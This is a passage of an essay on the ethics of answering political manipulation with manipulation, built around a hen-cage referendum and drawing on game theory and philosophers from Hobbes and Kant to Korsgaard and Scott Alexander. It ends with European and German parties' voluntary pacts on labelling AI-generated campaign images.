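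Modesty is more important when one person can act for everybody. Tomasik cites the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any member of a group can undo the restraint of all the others. Suppose ten groups campaign for the ban, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that manipulation is justified. The chance that at least one does so is 65%. Voters may then blame the whole movement, so each group should be more cautious than its own judgement suggests.

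An advocate who has doubts can still argue for her position. Tomasik notes that most new ideas are wrong, but that intellectual progress comes from people who investigate them anyway. A campaigner who is only 55% sure can still present the best honest case for the ban, and she may learn from the debate whether she was right.

Overconfidence may also affect pacts. *Effective altruism in a non ideal world* observes that people often overestimate how far their views will prevail in an open debate. That should make them more willing to agree to a pact, but it could also make them suspect cheating when they lose.

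### What does the model leave out?

It leaves out the shared harm, c, from lost trust. At p = 0.8, manipulating first raises the correct view's chance by only 0.04. If the lost trust lowered that view's chances in later debates by more than that, manipulating first would do more harm than good. Replying in kind raises the chance by 0.24, so only a much larger additional loss would outweigh the gain.

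The model also assumes a single contest. Suppose instead that the question comes up three times, with independent results, and the view that wins at least twice prevails. Under honest debate, the correct view then prevails 78% of the time. A lone manipulator who manipulates in all three contests prevails 97% of the time, and the confidence she needs in her view before starting rises from 75% to about 80%.

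An advocate who may be wrong has reason to keep debates open as well as to win them. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* similarly argues that developers of very powerful AI should try to make the future great "on its own terms" without locking in the moral opinions of people today.

The most doubtful assumption is that honest debate favours the correct view. The experiments on conspiracy theories, where a rule of accuracy favoured the side that was usually right, give it some support on factual questions. The evidence is weaker for values. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in the Forethought essay on moral convergence, point out that we judge past values by the standards that won. Almost any history would therefore look like progress to the people it produced, which makes the end of legal slavery and the spread of equal rights weak evidence that honest debate favours the correct values.

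They also suspect that if there is an objectively correct morality, it would strike most people as strange or even alien. People might then reject it even after an honest debate. If the correct view won only 40% of honest contests, even advocates who wanted it to win would prefer mutual manipulation, which would give it a 50% chance. This possibility is a reason to doubt the model when it is applied to basic values, but it is a weak reason to manipulate, because an advocate who distrusts everyone else's moral judgement this much should also be suspicious of her own.

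If there is no objectively correct morality, "correct" could mean the view she would hold after careful reflection. But her rival's reflection might lead him to a different view, so both could be correct by their own standards. The argument for a pact would still apply to their disagreements about facts, such as how much pain hens feel. It would be weaker for any disagreement that remained once they agreed on the facts, because a debate that moved voters towards her considered view might move them away from his.

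### What if she wants her own values to win anyway?

Many advocates may not care about being correct in the way the model assumes. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish wanting to do whatever is best from wanting particular things that one believes are best. A person of the second kind might keep fighting for hens even after learning that something else mattered more. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would dismiss the idea of reflecting on what is good, expect their views to survive that reflection, or dislike the person they would become through it.

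Doubt about her own view does not stop an advocate like this from manipulating first. Her view wins 90% of the time if she alone manipulates, and at most 70% of the time if neither side does. If her rival manipulates, manipulating too raises her chance from 10% to 50%. She should therefore manipulate in either case, whatever p is.

An advocate who thought her view was probably wrong would refuse even a reliable pact, as would a hen campaign that knows its case is the weaker one. So in the model, refusing a pact that is sure to hold suggests that an advocate privately doubts her case. Real advocates may have better reasons to refuse, such as expecting the other side to cheat or to outspend them in an honest contest.

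Self-interest can also support some generosity towards rivals. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) argues that even people who don't care at all about another group's values should help that group when doing so requires little sacrifice, unless the group proves uncooperative.

### Is moral advocacy a zero-sum contest?

Some people doubt that the campaigner should try to spread her values at all, even honestly. In *Against moral advocacy* (2013), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano discussed attempts to change society's values for the long term, for example by making people care more about animals or God. He thought it far-fetched that this would work, but his main objection was that it wouldn't be particularly desirable even if it did.

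*Considerations for growing the pie* quotes some of his reasons. People with different values can spend their resources on making the world better by everyone's standards, which he calls increasing the size of the pie, or on increasing their own share. They would all prefer a world in which everyone worked to increase the size of the pie. People are also more willing to help with a cause most of them consider good than with an attempt "to distort the values of the future at their expense".

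Christiano adds that he would often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even without a realistic hope that the other side would reciprocate. He asks the reader to imagine playing against a perfect copy of themselves, who would presumably make the same choice. Two rival advocates are not copies, but they may reason alike. If each is 80% sure of being right, and one thinks there is more than a 71% chance that her rival will choose as she does, the correct view has a better chance given that she is honest. This argument is controversial because her choice is evidence of his but doesn't cause it.

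A commenter on the LessWrong post objects that the biggest winners in real life often talk about growing the pie while arranging to take it. The commenter prefers mechanisms that prevent this, such as free software licences that stop a project's leader from shutting out the people who built it. The post accepts that it may be right to put some effort into claiming one's own share. A group that gave up advocacy altogether would be even more exposed to a manipulator than one that kept arguing honestly.

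According to Tobias Baumann's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, Christiano argues that spreading values is often zero-sum, meaning that one side's gains are the other's losses. On this view, if one group promotes its values, others promote opposing ones, and nothing changes overall. Baumann, who favours advocacy aimed at reducing suffering, replies that values are almost never exact opposites. For example, hardly anyone wants hens to suffer for its own sake, and an egg producer might not mind if people became kinder in general.

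That reply works better for broad ideals than for particular campaigns. Baumann observed in 2017 that no movement was fighting *against* concern for animals, but a ban on cages has opponents with money at stake. He also gives a more useful reply, which divides the effects of advocacy in two. Some effects give people arguments and help them reach the position they would endorse on reflection. Others merely promote the advocate's values, and only these are uncooperative.

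Tomasik makes nearly the same distinction. An activist who uses evidence, logic and clear thought experiments to persuade people to oppose the death penalty does more than move supporters from one camp to the other. She also leaves them better informed, which most of them should welcome. If she uses deceptive images, ominous music or smears, she hurts the losing side as much as she helps her own. In the model, too, everyone who wants the correct view to win benefits from honest debate and is worse off if mutual honesty gives way to mutual manipulation.

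Tomasik lets the listener decide which methods of persuasion are legitimate. He imagines a farmer, Joe, who believes that African Americans deserve to be slaves and doesn't want anyone to change his mind. Since Joe regards all persuasion as underhanded, Tomasik accepts that even a purely intellectual argument technically harms him, and suggests that the other side might offer him a couple of shirts in exchange for listening. This seems to give Joe too much say. An argument that would fail to persuade if its conclusion were false still tracks the truth when the listener resents it, and the people Joe would enslave have more at stake than he does.

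Where advocacy is zero-sum, both sides could agree to spend less on it. Tomasik discusses a 2008 proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord that charities on opposite sides of an issue such as gun control cancel out some of their spending and give the money to a cause they both support. He suggests several reasons why this hasn't caught on. Each side may overrate its own effectiveness, and the less effective side won't want to admit that it is less effective by accepting worse than a one-for-one exchange. Opposing groups also do things that don't cancel out. Planned Parenthood, for example, provides health services in addition to lobbying. Some donors may give mainly to show which side they are on.

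Ord's proposal suits manipulation better than honest argument. If each hen campaign planned to spend £1 million on deceptive ads that would leave both sides with an equal chance of winning, they could give the £2 million to a children's hospital instead, and the correct view would be no less likely to win. If they cancelled honest campaigns, voters would lose the arguments that gave the correct view its advantage.

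## Is it right to answer manipulation with manipulation?

In the model of the uncertain advocate, answering manipulation with manipulation raised the correct view's chance of winning from 26% to 50%. That doesn't settle whether it is morally permissible, because she would have to deceive voters who have done nothing wrong.

Suppose that two weeks before the vote on cages, the campaign against the ban fills local forums with posts from hundreds of invented farmers. They all describe going bankrupt after a similar ban elsewhere, though only one farm in ten closed there. The campaign for the ban has statements from three real farmers who gave up cages and stayed in business, but hardly anyone notices them. A volunteer offers to generate five hundred more. She points out that most farms did survive, so the stories would be false only in their details.

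### Does the rival's cheating free the honest side?

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), gives the classic argument for answering manipulation with manipulation. He thinks we should always want everyone to follow moral rules, but that we don't always have to follow them ourselves. Someone who kept all his promises where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others" and bring about his own ruin. Hobbes thinks the rules can't require this, because their purpose is to keep people alive. Where no power can enforce rules, people are in a state of war, and Hobbes calls force and fraud the "cardinal virtues" of war.

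The hen campaign is hardly in that position. Hobbes is writing about people who could be killed, and the campaign risks only losing a vote. The hens have more at stake, but Hobbes thinks people can't make agreements with animals. The region also has courts and police, even if they seldom punish fake posts. Hobbes's permission is also very broad, because in a state of war people may strike first out of fear, and each person judges whether their own fear is reasonable. On that principle, a campaign could invent farmers merely because it suspected its rival was about to do the same.

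Hobbes is much stricter about deceiving one's own allies. He imagines a "fool" who thinks it reasonable to break agreements whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes replies that nobody survives a war alone, and that a group would keep such a person only by mistake. The hen campaign depends on donors, volunteers and sympathetic voters, and inventing farmers would deceive many of them too.

In *Criteria of Negro Art*, W. E. B. Du Bois (1926) objected to propaganda "confined to one side while the other is stripped and silent". Speaking to a conference of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, he complained that white publishers wanted only demeaning stories about black people. A magazine had rejected one young writer's story about black characters, then accepted it after he changed their colour and the setting and sent it back under another name. Du Bois didn't mind white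 writers promoting their own people, as long as black writers could do the same.

He said that an artist's freedom is "ever bounded by Truth and Justice", so his claim that all art is propaganda doesn't support the volunteer's plan. He told his audience, "We can afford the Truth," and criticised black readers who denied that black people had any faults. In an earlier essay, *Negro Art* (1921), he thought it fair to ask for work that showed the best in black people, since others judged them by their criminals, but he defended the artist's right to "paint us whole". He wanted true stories to get a hearing. In the hen case, that is a reason to promote the three real farmers as loudly as possible. Five hundred invented ones would make them even harder to find.

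The philosopher Herbert Marcuse argued in *Repressive Tolerance* (1965) that treating all opinions equally helps powerful groups if they control the media and have already shaped how people think. If a magazine prints a favourable and an unfavourable report on the FBI side by side, readers who already admire the FBI will probably believe the favourable one. Marcuse concluded that such readers need information "slanted in the opposite direction" before they can judge for themselves. He would also have denied freedom of speech and assembly to movements that promote aggression or discrimination, and even to those that oppose extending medical care. He accepted that only an extreme danger to the whole of society could justify this, but believed society was constantly in such danger.

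Even Marcuse doesn't clearly support inventing farmers. He wanted people to be able to find out the truth for themselves, and believing in imaginary farmers doesn't help them do that. His argument also requires someone to decide which side deserves the extra help. He thought anyone who had learned to think rationally and independently could decide this, but that a thoroughly indoctrinated society would have few such people. The campaign against the ban could easily present itself as the oppressed side, with small farmers facing rich city charities. A critic in The New York Review of Books complained that Marcuse treated the majority as "objects of benevolent revolutionary concern" who had no voice of their own.

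His point about unequal influence is easier to accept. In a 1968 postscript he asked for more than equal representation for the left, to make up for its lack of money and media access. A campaign could ask a forum to give its real farmers extra prominence for the same reason, without deceiving anyone.

### Does the duty to be honest still hold?

Immanuel Kant, in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), defends honesty in a much harder case, where a murderer asks whether your friend is hiding in your house. The French writer Benjamin Constant had argued that you owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. Kant replied that if you can't avoid answering, you must answer truthfully. A lie wouldn't wrong the murderer, who has no right to force an answer, but it would wrong humanity in general by helping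 to make people's statements less credible, and contracts depend on that credibility.

Kant also holds the liar responsible for whatever follows from the lie. Suppose you tell the murderer that your friend is out, not knowing that your friend has just slipped away. If the murderer then meets him in the street and kills him, Kant thinks people could justly blame you for the death, because the neighbours might have caught the murderer searching the house if you had told the truth.

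Many readers find Kant's conclusion about the murderer appalling. It is much easier to agree with him about the invented farmers, because nobody is forcing the campaign to post anything, and if it does post, it can say what it knows. Constant's more lenient principle wouldn't permit the plan either. The voters haven't done anything to lose their right to the truth, and although the rival's lies might injure the hens, the truth about farm closures wouldn't.

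Kant's concern for credibility resembles the shared cost, c, but his objection doesn't depend on the size of the loss. Even if five hundred more fakes hardly reduced trust in a forum already full of them, he would object that the campaign was breaking a rule on which all testimony depends. An advocate who cares only about consequences still has reason to hesitate, because if a journalist exposes the invented farmers, voters will probably stop believing the three real ones too.

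Sissela Bok's *Lying* (1999) has separate chapters on lying to liars and lying to enemies. Bok defines a lie as a statement the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive someone, as *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* explains. The volunteer's stories are lies by this definition, even though most farms did survive, because the volunteer knows the farmers in them don't exist.

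According to WWURA's review of *Lying*, Bok thinks that a liar takes away other people's power to make an informed choice. She also describes liars as free riders, who want the benefits of lying without the risk that others will lie to them. Even against a dishonest rival, the campaign would be free riding on everyone else's honesty, because its invented farmers would persuade voters only because most people who describe their own lives online are real.

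If lying is wrong because it takes away someone's power to choose, it matters whose power it takes away. The rival's dishonesty may weaken its own right to complain about the invented farmers, but not the voters' right. Lies that politicians defend as necessary against an enemy often deceive people other than the enemy. John Mearsheimer argues in *Why Leaders Lie* that leaders lie to other countries less often than one might think, and seem more likely to lie to their own people about foreign policy.

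A campaign may also find it hard to stop at one justified lie. A review of *Lying* in the New York Review of Books credits Bok with showing how people can move gradually from harmless deceptions to dangerous ones. Doctors who get used to giving patients placebos without telling them may go on to use placebos in experiments. A campaign that invents farmers to answer a rival's fake farmers might later invent them to answer a misleading statistic.

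### Is lying to a liar self-defence?

Christine Korsgaard's *The Right to Lie* (1986) tries to keep Kant's ideals without his conclusion that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer. She applies two of Kant's tests, which he regarded as versions of the same moral law, and finds that they give different results.

Kant's Formula of Universal Law forbids acting on a principle that you couldn't want everyone to follow. As Korsgaard reads it, an action fails if it would stop working once everyone did it. Making false promises to get money fails because nobody would believe such promises if everyone made them. But lying to the murderer at the door passes. He presumably hides his intentions and thinks you don't know he is a murderer, so he would believe you even if everyone always lied to murderers. By deceiving you, he has put himself in what Korsgaard calls a "morally unprotected position".

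The Formula of Humanity, which forbids treating people merely as means, is stricter. Korsgaard thinks it rules out every lie, because nobody can agree to a transaction while being wrong about what it is. Suppose someone asks you for a loan and falsely promises to repay it. If you know the promise is false and hand over the money anyway, you have made a gift rather than accepted the promise. If you don't know, you had no chance to agree to what was really happening, and the liar has used your reasoning as a tool.

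Korsgaard's solution is to use the two tests at different levels. The Formula of Humanity describes how people should treat each other in ordinary life. When living up to it would make someone a tool of evil, it becomes a goal to work towards, and the Formula of Universal Law limits what they may do in the meantime. You may then lie to a liar in self-defence, much as you may resist force with force. She thinks a good person *would* lie to the murderer, both to help the friend and out of self-respect, since the murderer is trying to exploit their honesty. Even so, it makes sense to regret having to lie.

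This is probably the best argument for answering lies with lies, but it doesn't fit the invented farmers. The voters haven't deceived anyone, so they haven't put themselves in an unprotected position. The plan may also fail the more lenient test. If every campaign answered fake witnesses with its own, voters would learn to distrust witnesses, and the trick would stop working. The volunteer could reply that voters don't know her rival has cheated, so they wouldn't realise she had a reason to lie. The trick might then still work if cheating were rare enough for voters to go on trusting most witnesses, but deceiving them still wouldn't be self-defence.

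Korsgaard's argument does support some lies to the rival. If one of the rival's staff pretends to be a journalist to find out who leaked footage from a farm, the campaign could lie to protect the source. A campaigner could also pretend to want a job writing the rival's fake posts to collect evidence. In both cases, the person being lied to is helping to deceive others.

Lying to a deceiver isn't always the best response. Korsgaard imagines a philanthropist who pretends to be taking a survey so that he can find people who deserve his money. If you know what he is doing, her argument can't show that lying to him to get the money is wrong, but she thinks it better to tell him you know about the trick. She would recommend the same with the murderer if it would work.

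Her account is also open to dispute. Alexander Pruss argues in *Kantian Maxims and Lying* that the Formula of Universal Law does forbid lying to the murderer. If he is right, the formula can't mark the limit of what people may do in self-defence, as she wants it to, and the case for deceiving even the rival is weaker.

### What happens to the voters?

The volunteer might reply that many of the voters are already deceived, and that her stories would only cancel out the false impression. This is a good reply, but her lies and her rivals' lies will reach different people.

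Suppose 400 of 1,000 undecided voters see the rival's posts and 600 see hers, and that seeing the rival's posts doesn't change a voter's chance of seeing hers. Voters who see neither correctly believe that 10% of farms closed. The rival's posts raise a voter's estimate by 10 percentage points, and hers lower it by 10.

| Which fake posts they saw | Voters | Share of farms they think closed |
|---|---|---|
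| **Neither** | 240 | 10% |
| **Only the rival's** | 160 | 20% |
| **Only hers** | 360 | 0% |
| **Both** | 240 | 10% |

Since she posted, the number of voters who are wrong has risen from 400 to 520, including 360 people she deceived whom the rival never reached. Someone who looked only at the average estimate might think the plan had worked, because it moved closer to the truth, from 14% to 8%. If she had sent an honest correction to the same 600 people, and only half of those who needed it had believed it, 280 voters would still be wrong.

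Her plan would work better if she sent the stories only to people who had seen the rival's posts, but then she could send those people the correction instead. Lying would be tempting only if they would believe her stories about invented farmers but not the correction. Even then, they would have the right estimate for a bad reason, and nothing would protect them from the next invented stories.

Voters can't easily solve the problem by giving permission in advance, either. Marshall, who called political persuasion prima facie disrespectful, suggests that underhand rhetorical tricks may be permissible if someone has freely agreed to them, fully understanding what might happen. Korsgaard doubts that agreeing to be deceived makes much sense. A patient can ask a doctor to keep bad news from her, but then she can't be sure the doctor's answers are true. Voters who agreed to let campaigns use "corrective"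 lies would have the same reason to doubt everything the campaigns told them.

The plan is hardest to reject if the fake posts appear the night before the vote, too late to expose them, and the result can't be reversed. Kant would still forbid it. People who judge actions by their consequences might allow it if the stakes were high enough and they were confident enough of being right. But Marshall points out that even a justified lie can leave the liar owing an apology, and that the people who believed it could reasonably resent it. A campaign that took this seriously would have to plan to confess after the vote. If it would never dare to confess, it probably doesn't believe that voters would accept its excuse.

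### When may a campaign stop debating politely?

A campaign that refuses to lie doesn't have to keep calmly presenting evidence to people who can't take it in. Political theorists who favour deliberative democracy, in which citizens settle questions by exchanging reasons, have asked how its supporters should act when others don't cooperate. Peter Levine, summarising Archon Fung's work, lists inequality, secrecy, threats and prejudice among the things besides argument that decide political outcomes.

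Fung (2005), in *Deliberation Before the Revolution*, looks for a position between always sticking to reasoned debate and allowing anything until society becomes fair. He compares it to civil disobedience and sets four conditions. Activists who turn to pressure should still aim to make real deliberation possible. They should assume that opponents are willing to deliberate until events show otherwise, and they should try persuasion and fair procedures first. The pressure they use should be proportionate to how far their opponents have refused to deliberate.

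In the hen case, the campaign would first show its evidence to the rival's leaders, who might not know what a contractor had done in their name. It could propose that a neutral person check both sides' witnesses. If the leaders refused, it could ask the forums to remove the posts, and then picket the rival's office. Inventing five hundred farmers would be hard to justify even after all these steps, because it wouldn't bring reasoned debate any closer. It would also have to stay secret, whereas civil disobedience is usually done openly. Korsgaard, following John Rawls, prefers civil disobedience to violence partly because it expresses the democratic principles that its supporters hope to realise.

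The philosopher David Estlund makes the related argument in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that people in an unfair debate need not always behave as they would in an ideal one. When power has already interfered with reasoning, sharp or disruptive behaviour may offset some of the damage. If one side has bought all the speaking time at a meeting, for example, an interruption may let the audience hear an argument they would otherwise miss.

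One departure from the rules can offset another if it lets the audience compare both sides. The interruption did this for people at the meeting, but a second round of fake posts would leave voters comparing two sets of false stories. The hen campaign could therefore use Estlund's argument to justify being loud, but it would be much harder to use it to justify lying.

### How hard can an honest campaign hit back?

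Exposing the fake farmers is the most direct response. The campaign could show that no farm exists at the addresses they give, or that one photograph appears under five names. In the conspiracy experiments, people who heard a full correction ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start, so exposure can do more than undo a lie's effect. But the campaign has to be careful about whom it accuses, because some real farmers oppose the ban and may sound much like the fake ones. Calling them frauds would be unfair and would mislead voters about how much real opposition there is.

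Ridicule can carry news of a deception to people who would never read a report. A cartoon of one exhausted farmer going bankrupt in five counties on the same day makes the evidence easy to remember. But ridicule can be disrespectful even when it isn't deceptive. Korsgaard notes that Kant counted mockery among the failures of respect and thought we should look for some truth even in a foolish opinion. Hobbes made it a law of nature not to show contempt for others, because contempt provokes people to fight. Both are good reasons to mock the fake farmers and not the voters who believed in them. A campaign that makes people ashamed to oppose the ban also puts pressure on them that has nothing to do with whether the ban is a good idea.

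A boycott is a form of pressure rather than persuasion. Marcuse suggested that small groups could use boycotts and refusals to take part against the views he opposed. If an egg company paid for the fake posts, the hen campaign could ask shoppers to avoid it until it withdraws them. That would give the company a reason to stop lying, and it wouldn't deceive anyone. But boycotting every business whose owner opposes the ban would also punish honest opponents, and it would silence good arguments as effectively as bad ones.

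An honest campaign can also be emotional. Marcuse complained about newscasters who report the murder of civil rights workers in the tone they use for the weather, "being calm where one should be enraged". Du Bois told his audience about a couple with one white daughter and one brown one. When the white daughter was to marry a white man, the mother forbade the brown daughter to attend the wedding, and the brown daughter killed herself. Du Bois told the story in a few sentences, and he wanted it to upset his listeners. If such a story is true and the injustice is common, their distress helps them understand the injustice.

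In a note on Plato, Korsgaard writes that every argument has to be presented in some form, and part of its appeal will come from the speaker's style or charm. She says Plato asked whether a speaker can use that appeal to draw attention to good reasons instead of distracting from them. One of the three real farmers could tell voters how frightened he was of losing his farm when the ban came in, and how relieved he was when the farm survived. He could use the attention his fear attracted to tell them that one farm in ten did close.

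## Can rivals keep each other honest by reciprocity?

In early 2014 the blogger Scott Alexander debunked a false statistic about rape accusations, and an activist attacked him for it in a Facebook thread. The activist thought politics was a war and Alexander was weakening his own side. He also saw no point in holding back in the hope that opponents would too, because his choice of weapons had "zero impact on whether or not those weapons are used against me". Alexander (2014) replied in an essay, *In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization*, which gives the activist the pseudonym "Andrew Cord".

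If Cord was right, there can be no reciprocity norm, because under such a norm each side restrains itself only as long as the other does. The thread had begun under a post by another blogger, Jeff Kaufman, who summed up the dispute the same day in *Lying for the Cause* (2014). He thought it depended on how much our choice of tactics affects our opponents'. He leaned towards Alexander's view but was frustrated that nobody had a good sense of how large the effect was.

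### Can honesty survive without an enforcer?

Alexander compares lying to religious violence. Catholics and Protestants used to kill each other, then agreed to stop, and later agreed not to use the government to suppress each other's worship. Both sides gained. But governments enforced those agreements, and Alexander accepts that nobody could enforce a law against malicious lies. So he offers two explanations of how a rule can last without an enforcer.

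Alexander calls the first "reciprocal communitarianism". People willing to cooperate seek each other out and exclude those who aren't. Life is better inside their group, so more people join and accept its rules. He runs his own blog roughly this way, and thinks people come because they can learn a lot there if they aren't intellectually dishonest.

The second is "divine grace", a name he chose to remind himself that he doesn't understand it. It covers customs that people inherit but nobody designed. When Alexander lived in Ireland, a friend thought his support for abortion made him responsible for killing millions of babies, but she still invited him to dinner and didn't try to harm him. He sees a weaker custom of the same kind among politicians. One Republican claimed that his opponent voted for Obama's economic policies 97% of the time, when the figure covered votes of every kind. The Republican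 distorted a real number but didn't make one up. Alexander wants people to defend the limit against making numbers up, and to extend it by treating such distortions as lies too.

These examples suggest that Cord's "zero" is too low, but not that an advocate's restraint will change a particular rival's behaviour. The Republican may simply have been afraid of fact-checkers. Alexander also lists restrained movements that won, such as the early Christians and Gandhi's followers, but those that lost are easier to forget. He concedes that nonviolence did little for Jews under the Nazis, and that this kind of restraint is a good idea only in a society that already has some decent norms.

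Excluding liars is also harder for the hen campaigns. An honest charity can refuse to work with charities that fake footage, but it can't stop egg producers from talking to voters. Alexander mostly ignores dishonest outsiders, since the people he wants to talk to have already stopped listening to them. He is angrier at people who present themselves as honest allies and then lie. His method therefore works best within a movement. It could still help against a rival, because voters might trust a group of charities more if it expels members for lying.

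Alexander allows no exceptions for good causes. If one group is allowed to lie because it is oppressed, a second will claim the same right and a third will give up on the rule, which is very hard to renegotiate because it is unwritten.

In *LINK: In favor of niceness, community, and civilisation*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter gives a reason to be honest even if Cord was right about opponents. The commenter warns that a cause that lies attracts people who believe the lies. These recruits tell further lies that the first ones seem to justify, and the movement may eventually win power without caring about its original goal. For example, if the hen campaign invented a disease that spreads from caged hens, its new members might demand that farmers slaughter the hens. Another commenter doubts that liars suffer much for lying in public debate, because "nobody is keeping score".

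Gabriel Alfour (2023), in *For Civilization and Against Niceness*, objects that Alexander confuses following the rules with being pleasant. A court works better when the defence lawyer and the prosecutor attack each other's cases as hard as the rules allow. Alfour thinks bad research survives partly because scientists find it uncollegial to criticise each other harshly. Rules last only if someone punishes those who break them, and where everyone is expected to be nice, people who punish others suffer for it. Alexander also thinks customs survive partly because people punish the occasional offender, so the two disagree less than their titles suggest. But Alfour's point matters for any pact between rivals, since a campaign too polite to accuse anyone can't hold the other side to its promise.

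### How long must the contest last?

Suppose the hen campaigns expect to face each other repeatedly, with a chance d of another round after each one. Each promises to be honest until the other manipulates, and to manipulate in every round after that. As before, each campaign gets 50 voters a round if both are honest, 40 if both manipulate, and 57 if it alone manipulates.

A campaign that breaks the pact gains 7 voters now but loses 10 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is d + d² + d³ + …, or d/(1 − d). Keeping the pact is therefore at least as good as breaking it if 10d/(1 − d) is at least 7, which is true when d is at least 7/17, or about 0.41. Cord's claim is wrong in this game, because the rival's future choices depend entirely on what a campaign does now.

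The rival can respond only to manipulation it notices. If it notices with probability q in each round, the expected loss from cheating is 10qd/(1 − d), and the pact holds only if q is at least 0.7(1 − d)/d.

| Chance of another round (d) | Expected number of later rounds | Chance of detection needed (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 17.5% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 7.8% |

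The thresholds are the same for a campaign that plans to cheat in every round until its rival catches it. Mutual restraint can therefore survive poor detection when rivals expect to face each other for a long time. Two national parties that expect to compete for decades need to catch only a small share of each other's cheating, while two campaigns formed for a single referendum may have to catch most of it.

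Mistaken accusations make this harder. A campaign that loses voters may not know whether its rival cheated or had better arguments. Suppose d is 0.8 and there is a 10% chance in each honest round that a false alarm ends the pact for good. The pact is worth less to both sides, so the chance of detection needed to sustain it rises from 17.5% to 34.5%.

The campaigns could agree to forgive a breach after one round of mutual manipulation and then return to honesty. A false alarm would then do much less damage, but a cheat would also lose much less. With d at 0.8, the expected loss is 8 voters if detection is certain, barely more than the 7 gained, so the pact would need an 87.5% chance of detection to deter cheating.

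An honest campaign may also be unwilling to carry out its threat to retaliate. A campaign that believes it is wrong to deceive voters, even after a rival has done so, will stay honest whatever happens. A rival that knows this can manipulate in every round and get 57 voters each time. Committed honesty therefore weakens the pact, unless the honest side can punish cheating in some other way, such as exposing it or collecting a payment both sides agreed on in advance.

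If rival campaigns agree that a cheater must pay a penalty, a large penalty can make up for poor detection. Cheating gains a campaign 7 voters whatever its rival does. If there is a 20% chance that the rival can prove it, a penalty worth 35 voters to the campaign cancels the gain on average. Neither side has to manipulate anyone to enforce the agreement.

### Why does an expected lock-in undo the pact?

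The threat of retaliation works only if there will be later rounds, and a lock-in would end them. If both campaigns know that the next round is the last, neither will fear retaliation for manipulating in it, so both will manipulate. That also removes the reason to be honest in the current round, because honesty now won't make the rival honest in the next. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the pact fails as soon as both sides know when the contest will end.

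Even the possibility of lock-in can break the pact. Suppose d would normally be 0.8, but both campaigns think there is a 50% chance that the current round will settle the matter for good. That lowers d to 0.4, just below the 0.41 required to sustain the pact. A decisive round is also likely to matter more. If the current round is worth three times as much as each later one, cheating gains the equivalent of 21 voters, and d has to be at least 21/31, or about 0.68.

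In the LessWrong thread, Alexander made an exception for such cases. He thought defecting was usually bad in the long term but good in the short term. If you were fairly sure there would be no long term unless you solved your immediate problems, he wrote, defecting might make sense for you or your cause, though he wasn't sure about the world at large. Advocates who expect AI to lock in society's values soon could easily believe they are in that position. Even just thinking that their rivals believe this would give them a reason to defect.

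A reputation for principled honesty can delay the collapse. Suppose two rounds remain, and campaign A thinks there is a probability p that B will be honest to the end unless A cheats first. If A is honest now, it has a chance to cheat an honest B in the last round and get 57 voters instead of 40. Waiting is worthwhile if 17p is at least 7, so p again has to be at least 0.41. The delay does little to protect B, because A still cheats in the last round, which decides everything.

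A forfeit is more promising, because a campaign can lose a deposit even after the last round. The deposit would have to be large enough to matter to a side that had just won permanently. Someone independent of the winner would also have to hold it, because a party that has taken control of a country's courts could probably get its money back.

### What happened when political parties made pacts?

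Ten European political parties signed a voluntary code of conduct on 9 April 2024, two months before the European Parliament elections. According to International IDEA's *Code of Conduct for the 2024 European Parliament Elections* (2024), they promised not to use fake accounts or deceptive images of candidates, and to label AI-generated content clearly. They also agreed to remove material that broke the code and to review after the election how the code had worked. The code set no penalty for breaking it.

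One signatory was Identity and Democracy (ID), an alliance of far-right parties. ANSA (2024), the Italian news agency, had reported that ID would not sign, but International IDEA, which drafted the code, lists it as a signatory. Researchers at the Atlantic Council's DFRLab then found dozens of AI-generated images in ID's campaign material, only one of them labelled (*Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections*, 2024). Some showed migrants supposedly invading the European Union. ID had been posting such images since at least autumn 2023, before it signed the code, so the earliest ones didn't break it, but signing doesn't seem to have made ID start labelling them.

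National parties do most of the campaigning in European elections, but only seven of them signed the code, and none was French or Italian. ID signed, but its largest members, Marine Le Pen's Rassemblement National in France and Matteo Salvini's Lega in Italy, did not. DFRLab found AI images in both parties' campaigns. Alliance4Europe's *Salvini and Lega's electoral campaign uses non-watermarked AI images* counted 19 posts by Salvini and his party with apparently unmarked AI images, but noted that the code didn't apply to Lega because it hadn't signed.

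In *Artificial Elections*, Romano, Schueler and colleagues (2024) looked more widely, at the official accounts of 38 French parties and coalitions in May and June 2024. They found 51 posts with AI-generated images, none labelled by the party or the platform. Reconquête, a far-right party, posted 33 of them, and four other parties posted the rest. The other 33 parties and coalitions hadn't signed the code either, so their restraint can't be credited to it. They may have disliked AI images, feared embarrassment or not yet learned to make them.

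That restraint didn't last everywhere. AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) repeated the exercise for France's 2026 municipal elections and found that AI images had become a normal replacement for other campaign material. Most were still unlabelled, even when they contained a hidden watermark. Renaissance, President Macron's party, had posted none that the researchers could identify in 2024, but was among the heaviest users in 2026. Parties may have abandoned restraint once their rivals had, though cheaper and better tools would have had the same effect.

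Six German parties signed a more detailed pact on 22 December 2024, two months before the federal election. The SPD published it as *Vereinbarung zu einem fairen Bundestagswahlkampf* (2024). The parties promised not to use claims they knew were false, even when the claims came from outsiders, and to help correct them. They also promised to label AI-generated pictures, video and sound unmistakably, and not to use deepfakes to make rivals appear to say things they hadn't said. A party that saw a breach could raise it with the offending party's managers, but the agreement set no penalty and appointed no one to rule on complaints.

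The six were the Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens, the liberal FDP, the Left and the two conservative sister parties, the CDU and CSU. The same six had made a joint commitment for the European elections, according to *Richtlinien für die Kommunikation politischer Parteien in den sozialen Medien* by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2025). They therefore had the continuing relationship that reciprocity needs. But the far-right AfD wasn't involved, and the left-wing populist BSW refused to sign, as The Swiss Times (2024) reported in *Parties agree on fairness agreement for Bundestag elections*. The agreement rules out any cooperation with the AfD. That may have been right for other reasons, but it left the party that would use AI images most outside the agreement.

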